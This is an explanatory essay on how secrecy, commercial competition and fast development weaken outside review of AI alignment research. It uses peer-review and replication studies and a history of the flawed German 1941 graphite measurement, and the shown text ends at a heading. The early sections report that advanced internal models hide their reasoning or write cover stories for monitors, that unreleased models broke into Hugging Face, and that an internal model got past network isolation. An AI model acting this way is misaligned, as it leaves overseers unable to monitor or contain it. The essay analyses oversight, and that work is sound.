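# Loss of outside scrutiny when alignment work moves fast and behind closed doors

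## How secrecy, competition and speed can remove outside reviewers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and much of it concerns habits that models pick up in training. Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and earns a reward whenever it passes a test, even if it passes by sidestepping a safety rule. To catch this, researchers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they act, but this method is becoming less reliable. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources at and around the two American AI companies. Some told her that the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring it.

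A crunch is a short period in which AI advances very fast and researchers must solve the alignment problems they had postponed. The trigger is usually expected to be AI that does AI research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that news of Anthropic using AI to speed up its model development significantly was followed by concern that AI systems may soon build more powerful successors on their own. Researchers call this stage recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 post that Mills quotes, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

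The same speed-up explains why companies would leave much of the alignment work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A good alignment researcher takes years to train, and a crunch might last months. A company can run as many copies of an agent as its computers will hold, at all hours. If agents drive the work on making models more capable while people alone do the alignment work, alignment falls further behind every month. The proposed remedy is automated alignment research, which AI agents largely carry out. The best agents would probably be unreleased models, so the company would do the research internally and apply the results to its next model.

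Alignment results need to be checked. Insider review is done by colleagues within the same organisation or secrecy boundary, while outside scrutiny is done by people who do not work for, answer to or depend on the body that did the research.

### What each outside check needs

In peer review, independent specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. These referees need weeks or months and a text detailed enough to judge the method. They seldom rerun any of the work.

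Replication means repeating a study, with the original data or new data, to see whether the result holds. A replicator needs access to what was studied as well as the paper. In alignment research that usually means the model, often in several checkpoints (versions saved at intervals during training), along with the test questions, the code and enough computing power to run them. A smaller public model can sometimes stand in, but the question at issue is often whether a finding carries over to a stronger model.

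Outside critics are everyone else who reads a result and objects to it in public, including academics, engineers at rival firms, former employees and bloggers. They need the least of any reviewers, because they can start from a published text and nobody has to appoint them.

Referees, critics and researchers trying to replicate a result need time to check it before a company uses it. If they object only after the company has trained its next model with the disputed method, it is too late to prevent a failure, though their objection can help explain one.

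### Secrecy removes the model and the data

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own argument about how dangerous its models are, covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Model 2 outperforms Claude Mythos 5, which the outlet calls Anthropic's top public model, and that nobody outside the company can try it. One of the *Risk Report*'s central claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely in the models it covers. Outside academics who doubt this cannot test the claim on Model 2.

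Lack of access to a model is an obstacle specifically to checking claims about its behaviour. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without access to the model that helped to write it. A paper claiming that a model does not deceive its users only describes evidence that reviewers cannot check from the text alone.

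Reviewers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did get the text of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but under those terms both outcomes depended on the company's restraint.

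Selective release has a similar but milder effect. In September 2026 Google gave its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Anthropic had also kept Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes. Google said hackers could misuse Argon, which is a serious concern. But few others can verify the test results that Google itself published, as Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) points out. The article adds that restricted access also protects a competitive lead.

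By late 2026 the gap between internal and public models had grown. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, according to Mills's sources, and people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. But unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that neither company has formally decided to stop public releases.

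Companies that admit outside testers have also tended to bring them in too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently these testers often examined only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and would gain from deeper access, but its point about timing does not depend on that. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four groups of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive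 had pledged.

### Competition removes the text

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) relayed the newspaper's account, in which seven current and former staff described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now waited six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the passages in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers, the Google work behind modern language models, today.

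A six-month embargo delays outside reviewers, and in a crunch the delay could last the whole period. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind had also held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. With such selective publication, critics will find each published paper sound but get too favourable a picture overall. The accounts of the embargo and the withheld work both rely on unnamed staff. It is unclear whether the embargo still stands in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays a July 2026 Financial Times story that Google has reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year and is overhauling its research strategy, but that concerns priorities more than publication rules.

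Since 2023, a group of mostly academic researchers has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37.

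That fall overstates the change. The 2025 edition used new and stricter indicators and added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower and two scored higher, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stricter marking could easily explain the losses at Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6), but probably not those at OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% a year earlier to 30%.

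The index reports that companies run many evaluations of their flagship models but often describe them in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions will get an inflated score.

It is debatable how much of this is due to competition. Wan and colleagues attribute the wide spread of scores, with IBM at 95, to how much each company prioritizes transparency rather than to pressure on the whole industry. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest, so some markets seem to reward openness. The index shows that outsiders receive less text from several leading developers, but the DeepMind staff describe the motive at only one company.

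### Speed removes the time

Also in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days. Its eight sources described testing as less thorough and less well resourced than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM relayed in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but now sometimes had less than a week. The comparison is rough, since a minor update needs less testing than a new system. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its own rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether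 it had kept those promises.

Fast releases can also delay safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April and that it had still not appeared a week later. It also reported that OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks late. In both cases, critics could use the product before they had any safety claims to examine.

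By January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers had access only at the developer's discretion, and access before launch rarely began more than a few weeks ahead. Later that year, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network isolation. The company now assesses risk at several stages of development, unwire.hk reports, and says that its stricter requirements may delay releases. These changes give the company's own staff more time for review, but they give outside reviewers more time only if the company grants them access. In November 2026, Kumari observed in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still happens inside the firms that build the models.

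### How many errors insiders alone would miss

A company might argue that more staff, or thousands of AI agents, can make up for absent outsiders. This can work if reviewers find errors independently of one another. If each reviewer finds a given error with probability p, then n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, ten reviewers would miss only 2.8% of errors.

Now suppose that a share b of all errors lies in a shared blind spot, meaning that the whole group misses them for the same reason: a common assumption, say, or an instrument that everybody trusts. No insider finds these errors, however many insiders look. The remaining share, 1 − b, behaves as before. Insiders then miss

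b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^n

of all errors. With b = 0.2 the first term is 20%, and extra insiders can shrink only the second. An outsider who is free of the blind spot has a chance at both kinds. With two such outsiders the first term becomes 0.2 × 0.7², or 9.8%, and the second 0.8 × 0.7¹², or 1.1%. The table gives this case and some variations.

| Reviewers | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Ten insiders | 22.3% |
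| Twelve insiders | 21.1% |
| Twenty insiders | 20.1% |
| Ten insiders, two outsiders free of the blind spot | 10.9% |
| Ten insiders, two outsiders who share half of the blind spot | 16.0% |
| Ten insiders, two outsiders free of the blind spot but with p = 0.1 | 18.0% |

Doubling the number of insiders from ten to twenty raises the detection rate by about two percentage points, while adding two outsiders halves the misses. Even outsiders with a third of the insiders' skill help more than ten extra insiders.

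The values of p and b are illustrative. Researchers have measured how often journal referees catch errors, which helps in estimating p, but b is harder to estimate because it concerns errors that insiders do not see, so they cannot measure it by reviewing their own work. The case for outsiders depends on b. If b is zero, adding two outsiders reduces the misses from 2.8% to 1.4%, and a company that works alone loses little.

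The model also assumes that reviewers find errors independently, that every error outside the blind spot is equally easy to spot, and that the company corrects whatever anyone finds. Each assumption makes the result look better than it should, since real errors vary in difficulty and companies can ignore a warning. It is also doubtful that insiders and outsiders are equally skilled. Apollo Research concedes that developers have far more context on their own training runs than third parties can feasibly build up, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, credits outside assessors with independence and fresh perspectives. In the model, this roughly means that outsiders have a lower p and a smaller b. Outsiders still have blind spots, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors need to interview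 a company's employees because "they help you find your blind spots."

In automated alignment research, copies of one model would share their training and probably many of their mistakes, so even a thousand of them could leave the formula's miss rate at b. Anthropic's August risk report includes a review by Claude of the company's risk assessment. Under the formula, Claude counts as another insider because it is Anthropic's own model.

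### Why famous failures cannot supply the error rate

Wartime laboratories, weapons programmes and firms with secret products have all made errors that able insiders failed to notice, but these cases are a biased sample for estimating b. A secret project becomes a famous failure only if it goes wrong, the error matters, somebody later discovers it, and the papers come out. Closed projects that worked leave much less to write about, so a collection of well-known cases makes secrecy look worse than it was. Errors that nobody ever discovered are also missing, which makes secrecy look better. Nobody knows which distortion is larger. Because we don't know how many secret projects there were, five known failures are compatible with a true rate of five in ten or five in five thousand.

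The present-day evidence has a milder form of the same problem. The stories about DeepMind's publication rules and OpenAI's testing came from seven and eight people respectively who chose to speak to a newspaper, and colleagues who were satisfied had less reason to do so.

Measuring the error rate of closed projects would require a count of all such projects in some field and period, including the dull and abandoned ones. Independent checkers would have to review every project, or a random sample, by the same standard, whether or not anyone suspected a mistake. They would have to review comparable open projects in the same way, because published science also contains many errors, and only the difference between the two rates measures the effect of secrecy. For alignment work inside AI companies, this would require a register that lists each project when it starts, before anyone knows how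 it will turn out. Historical cases can show how a particular error got past many competent people and what finally exposed it, but not how common such errors are.

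## How many errors peer review and replication catch

Losing outside reviewers matters little if they seldom catch errors. Researchers can test referees by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many they report, which is far easier than counting the errors in secret projects.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Godlee et al. (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses to it and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or asking reviewers to sign their reports had no effect on how many weaknesses they noticed.

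Ten years later Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested whether training would help. They recruited 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal, and sent them the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. On the later papers they found 2.71 and 3.0, and training made only a slight difference.

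The reviewers were best at noticing biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. The reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the context of the study.

Across the two experiments, a single referee caught between 25% and 33% of the planted errors, so the earlier illustration's detection rate of 0.3 is about right for medical journals. Three referees who each caught a random 29% of the errors would together miss 36%. Real referees would probably miss more, since they tend to notice the same flaws.

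Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected in Times Higher Education that artificial studies take peer review out of its social context and tend to confirm what their designers already believed. Godlee's experiment partly addresses this objection. One of its five groups received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing about the study, and the team found no significant difference between the groups. But the experiments leave out the editor and the authors' replies. A referee who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest, so the counts may understate what referees noticed.

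AI reviewers score higher on tests of this kind. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all eleven together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the BMJ's referees, because the errors were of different kinds, and Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately chose errors that a reviewer can locate at a particular place in the text.

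In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper he had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the deletion. Omissions are hard for any reviewer to find from the text alone, and they are the easiest way for a company to make a report look better than the work behind it.

### Results that other laboratories could not repeat

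Referees judge whether a paper supports its conclusion, but only replication tests whether the result holds. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports the Open Science Collaboration's attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. The effect was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it, in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect in the replications was about half as large as in the originals.

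Some of the 64% of original findings that failed to replicate may still be true, because a replication can fail by chance or because the new team changed something that mattered. Gilbert, King and colleagues argued in *Science* the following year that such differences could explain much of the gap. The halved effect sizes are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that journals had mostly published studies that happened to get strong results.

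Drug companies did the best-known checks in biomedicine, because they wanted to build on published findings. For *Believe it or not* (2011), Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah of Bayer surveyed 67 in-house projects, most of them in cancer research. The company's results fully matched the published ones in only 20 to 25% of the projects. In almost two thirds, discrepancies delayed the project considerably or ended it.

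*Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) describes similar work at the American company Amgen, where scientists tried to confirm 53 "landmark" cancer studies and succeeded with six, or 11%. When they could not confirm a result, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction. Amgen had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, which are probably wrong more often than most, so the 11% does not describe cancer research as a whole.

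Company employees found the problems in these papers after referees had passed them, which suggests that open science does not always check itself better than a company does. A firm about to spend a large sum developing a drug has a stronger motive than an unpaid referee to learn whether the underlying finding is true.

But Bayer's and Amgen's scientists were outsiders to the research they tested. Their reputations did not depend on it, and they could test it only because the original authors had published. Neither company named the papers, and Amgen had signed agreements with some authors not to disclose contrary data, so nobody could easily check the companies' own work and readers had to take the 11% on trust. The two cases show that company staff can test other people's results very well, but they are much weaker evidence of how well staff test their own. Companies may also have less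 motive to check alignment work, because a drug based on a false finding will eventually fail in a trial, while a flawed alignment method might produce a model that only looks well behaved.

### Counting errors in published AI papers

Most peer-reviewed alignment research appears at machine-learning conferences. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimated how many errors get past those conferences' referees. They sampled 2,500 papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-5 listed objective mistakes in each paper, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradicted the text, and another removed false alarms.

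The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most mistakes were minor, but the checker marked at least one as potentially substantive in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

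The reliability of these counts depends on the checker. The researchers examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. To see how much it missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written, and it found 60% of them. Taken at face value, these two rates imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. But all 316 flags came from papers in which the checker had already reported a potentially substantive mistake, and nobody outside the team verified them.

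Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their AI reviewers on papers without planted errors, and an automated check judged 67% of the mathematical objections to the machine-learning papers to be false. This is a reason for more caution about Bianchi and colleagues' count, since 54% of the mistakes in it are mathematical. Their pipeline filtered for false alarms and humans checked a sample, so its error rate is probably much lower than 67%, but the average of 4.7 is still a rough estimate. The rise over time is better supported, since they used the same checker on every year's papers and the increase remained when they gave it only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper.

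Invented references are easier to count, because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported at least 100 confirmed fabrications across 51 papers, about 1% of those scanned. At least three referees had reviewed each paper, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

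Russinovich and colleagues (2026), cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), reported a higher rate. Roughly one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably fabricated. The rate may be higher partly because it includes probable cases as well as confirmed ones.

Invented references are a recent problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified nearly 300 affected papers at six language-processing conferences, while one such conference in 2024 had only two. NeurIPS had instructed its 2025 reviewers to flag invented references, according to a board statement quoted in *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The post also raises the question of what one false reference implies about the rest of a paper.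 It may imply little about the experiments, but it shows that several referees in a row did not check something that takes a minute to look up.

### How alignment researchers check one another now

Much alignment research is never peer reviewed. Researchers post preprints, or publish first on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers reply in the comments, often within days and in detail. Some authors later submit to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, but by then most of their intended readers have already read the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes this system and the case against it.

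Critics say that too few kinds of people work on alignment. Many alignment researchers share funders, offices and friends, and the Alignment Forum admits members only after existing members trust them. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, ignore their conferences and rediscover known methods. One group of researchers compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. The group said that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, tight-knit set of people who have argued that human-level or superhuman AI could arrive soon. It argued that their worries about AI may make them too quick to interpret what they see as a sign of AI going rogue.

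Company papers must also get through internal review before anyone outside can read them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts and commented mostly on how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. He said the prospect of being refused permission to publish also influenced which projects people took on.

The usual objection to peer review is that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world." The reviews may not be worth the wait either, since some overworked referees now have ChatGPT write them, a practice that ICML has condemned.

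This is a good argument against waiting for journals, but it does not answer the criticism that alignment research is insular. A sceptical academic can comment on a forum post as quickly as the author's friend can. In 2023 David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported why alignment researchers outside academia had told him they did not publish in conventional venues. They said they were too busy, did not know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Such a group can check its work quickly and still miss errors in assumptions that all its members share.

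In 2026 a group of researchers announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal meant to be faster than existing ones. They plan to pay referees and to publish a guide to each accepted paper, in which the referees explain whom it is for and what its caveats are. They hope to eventually cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, which might be fast enough to be some help in a crunch. But the journal will start with mostly theoretical work, which outsiders can already check from the text alone, and the organisers do not plan to accept replications of experiments at first.

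### Which errors each check finds

Referees mostly catch problems they can see in the paper, such as an unclear argument, a missing detail of the method, a conclusion that goes beyond the data, or a well-known design flaw like biased randomisation. They rarely detect a false result in a clearly written, properly designed study. Replicators can, which is why Amgen's scientists could reject papers that referees had accepted.

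Replication can also miss errors, because repeating a flawed design exactly tends to give the same misleading answer. Suppose a test is meant to measure honesty, but models pass it because they recognise that they are being tested. Other laboratories could rerun the test many times and get the same result.

Finding that kind of mistake requires questioning what the test measures, and referees are not especially good at this. A preliminary study published by the Peer Review Congress, a conference on journal reviewing, concluded that the BMJ's review process was effective at detecting errors in how researchers ran a study, a more favourable result than the planted-error experiments suggest. The process was much less effective at detecting errors in researchers' assumptions about how the thing they study works. Outside critics are more likely to question such assumptions because they do not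 share them. The comparison with ape-language research is a criticism of this sort, since it is about how to interpret the models' behaviour, and rerunning the experiments would not settle that.

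## The German graphite measurement of 1941

In January 1941 two physicists in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got more than twice the true value for carbon. They worked for Germany's secret nuclear programme, so no journal referee or foreign laboratory could check the figure. A year later the programme gave up on graphite. It never built a working reactor, and many writers have blamed Bothe. But the story is more complicated, because surviving documents show that a colleague found the likely mistake within three months.

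### Why a reactor needs a moderator

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons. At least one of these has to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. The new neutrons are fast, and as they slow down they pass through a range of speeds at which uranium-238, the common form of uranium, tends to absorb them without splitting. Neutrons slower than this readily split the rare form, uranium-235. Reactor designers therefore add a moderator, a material with light nuclei that slows neutrons through collisions.

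A good moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. That left hydrogen, deuterium, beryllium and carbon, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official American account of the bomb project. Ordinary water contains hydrogen but absorbs too many neutrons unless the uranium has extra uranium-235, which the Germans could not produce in quantity. In practice they had to choose between carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. Heavy water absorbs very few neutrons, but when the war began a single Norwegian plant made all of it, about 20 litres a year, while graphite was an ordinary industrial product.

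Whether graphite would work depended on its absorption cross section, the effective target area a nucleus presents to a neutron it might absorb. Physicists measure it in barns or, for carbon, millibarns (thousandths of a barn). In 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known theorist, estimated 3 millibarns for carbon, and by February 1940 he doubted that even pure carbon would work. Two months later his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a reactor could not multiply neutrons at all if the cross section reached 7.8 millibarns.

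### What Bothe and Jensen did

*Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit* (Bothe and Jensen, 1941), a ten-page typescript, describes the experiment. Bothe and Jensen built a sphere of graphite blocks 110 cm across, using what they thought was probably the purest carbon made in bulk, from Siemens Plania. They put a neutron source at the centre, wrapped the sphere in rubber and lowered it into a tank of water. Some neutrons escaped into the water, slowed down there and drifted back into the graphite.

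To count the returning neutrons, they left small samples of dysprosium overnight at 6 cm and 50 cm from the centre. Dysprosium becomes radioactive when it absorbs slow neutrons. They then repeated the measurement with a layer of cadmium around the sphere to block slow neutrons coming back from the water. The difference between the two runs gave the number of neutrons that had entered from outside. These neutrons become rarer towards the centre, and the drop is steeper if the graphite absorbs more of them.

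They found 1.36 times as many at 50 cm as at 6 cm. Heisenberg's value for carbon would have given about 1.11. From the ratio they calculated a diffusion length ℓ, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them, of 36 cm instead of the expected 61. The absorption cross section follows from

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛℓ²)

where N is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre and σₛ is the scattering cross section, the target area for deflecting a neutron rather than absorbing it. This came to about 9.2 millibarns for the graphite as a whole.

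Bothe and Jensen then tested whether impurities caused the extra absorption. They burned 3.6 kg of the graphite, pressed the remaining 3.3 g of ash into a disk and measured how many slow neutrons it absorbed. If impurities had been the only cause, the disk should have absorbed about 25%, but it absorbed only 7%. They subtracted the effect of the ash and attributed the rest to carbon itself, which gave 7.5 ± 1 millibarns. Heisenberg had calculated that a reactor would only just work at 3 millibarns, so they judged even pure carbon hardly usable without enriched uranium. Höcker's limit of 7.8 millibarns was within the uncertainty of their result.

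They considered whether an impurity might have escaped during the burning but thought this very unlikely, because the factory had already heated the graphite to a much higher temperature. A colleague's analysis of an earlier sample had also found no boron, which absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon.

The argument was reasonable but wrong. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) simulated the experiment with modern nuclear data and put the true value for carbon at about 3.2 millibarns. The Siemens graphite contained roughly seven boron atoms per million carbon atoms, enough to more than double its absorption. Some boron lodges inside the carbon crystals during manufacture and escapes as an oxide when the graphite burns, so it was missing from the ash. Chemists did not fully understand this until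 the 1950s.

Bothe and Jensen also used too low a scattering cross section, 4 barns rather than about 4.9, which inflated their result by about a fifth. In a 1967 interview, Heisenberg instead blamed air trapped between the blocks. Park and colleagues reject this because, in their simulation, 1% air would have raised the graphite's absorption to 17.7 millibarns, far above anything Bothe measured. In *Walther Bothe's Graphite* (2020), Reed also considers the experiment well conceived and well executed, although its result was mistaken.

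### The same puzzle in New York

Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had emigrated to New York, was studying graphite at Columbia University with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi obtained 3.0 millibarns for carbon, which was almost exactly right. Park and colleagues think this was luck, because impurities in the graphite should have raised the figure while a flaw in the method lowered it. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

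Szilard had been asking manufacturers for their purest graphite since 1939. In December 1940 Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at National Carbon, analysed a sample by spectroscopy, which identifies elements by the light they give off, and reported 0.78 parts of boron per million by weight. In early January 1941 Fermi measured the ash of the same make of graphite and found that it absorbed less than half as many neutrons as MacPherson's figure implied.

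Bothe and Jensen ran into the same shortfall two weeks later, but they had no direct measurement of the boron in their graphite to compare with the ash. Szilard had one, and on 17 January he wrote to MacPherson that most of the boron might be escaping as vapour during the burning. MacPherson replied, with reasoning much like Bothe's, that for theoretical reasons any such loss would be small and that more work on the question was not worthwhile. Szilard kept asking, and within days the National Bureau of Standards (1941), a government laboratory, told him that it had considered removing the boron with chlorine.

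Szilard's suspicion alone did not solve the problem. National Carbon told him that boron-free graphite would take more research than it was willing to do, and in February 1941 he thought beryllium or heavy water more promising. In the winter of 1941–42, physicists from the American project learned that another firm, Speer Carbon, was using unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. A test pile of Speer graphite nearly sustained a chain reaction in May 1942. National Carbon then made a purer grade under a government order giving the work top priority, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran that December.

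Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime measurements with the modern scattering value. The figures are in millibarns.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, standard grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon, purified grade | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | | 3.2 |

So Bothe and Jensen's measurement was nearly right for the graphite they had, which was worse than any Fermi considered, but badly wrong for carbon itself.

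### How the American figure stayed secret

Szilard had wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions since well before the war. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard nearly succeeded in early 1939, when American and British physicists agreed to delay their papers. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, partly because they believed American results were already leaking out, and the plan collapsed.

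By 1940 scientists in the countries at war had stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists still could. In February Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design. When he asked Fermi to withhold the new value for carbon, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. George Pegram, who headed physics at Columbia, eventually asked Fermi to keep the value secret, and he did.

The government had declined to impose censorship, so in June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised it himself. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and a committee circulated them by mail for comment and decided which could appear. Withheld papers still received comments from a few trusted scientists, but others, including the Germans, could not check the papers or learn from them.

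Weart suggests that publishing the carbon value might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since German physicists would have had a figure of 3.0 to compare with Bothe's 7.5. This is plausible, but publication would not have explained the difference, because Szilard did not work out that boron was escaping until seven months after Breit's censorship began. German physicists would also have learned little they did not already suspect. Heisenberg had also estimated 3.0, and the gap between his figure and Bothe's had already led one of Bothe's colleagues to look for boron.

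### Hanle's correction

That colleague was Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen. In March 1940 he and Georg Joos had reported to the Army Ordnance Office, which ran the programme, that boron was the most dangerous impurity in carbon. They found almost none in carbon made from sugar, and Joos proposed having a few kilograms made and testing them at Heisenberg's institute.

On 18 April 1941, three months after Bothe and Jensen finished their report, Hanle wrote that the Siemens graphite contained between two and ten boron atoms per million. Nine per million would account for the whole gap between Bothe's figure and Heisenberg's. Hanle also suggested that boron had escaped from the ash as a volatile oxide, the explanation Szilard had reached in New York.

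The Army gave reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. When Bothe and Jensen published their paper in a journal in September 1944, they allowed for a small possibility that a little boron had escaped the ash, but still put carbon's absorption cross section at 6.4 millibarns.

The Army took Hanle's finding into account in its review of the programme, dated 28 February 1942. It repeated Bothe and Jensen's 7.5 but added that the true value was probably lower, because a later examination had found some boron. But it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make, and so kept graphite off its list of promising moderators. In March, Hanle narrowed his estimate to between six and eight boron atoms per million and described a way to remove the boron, but noted that this was worth doing only if anyone was still considering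 carbon.

### Whether the error changed anything

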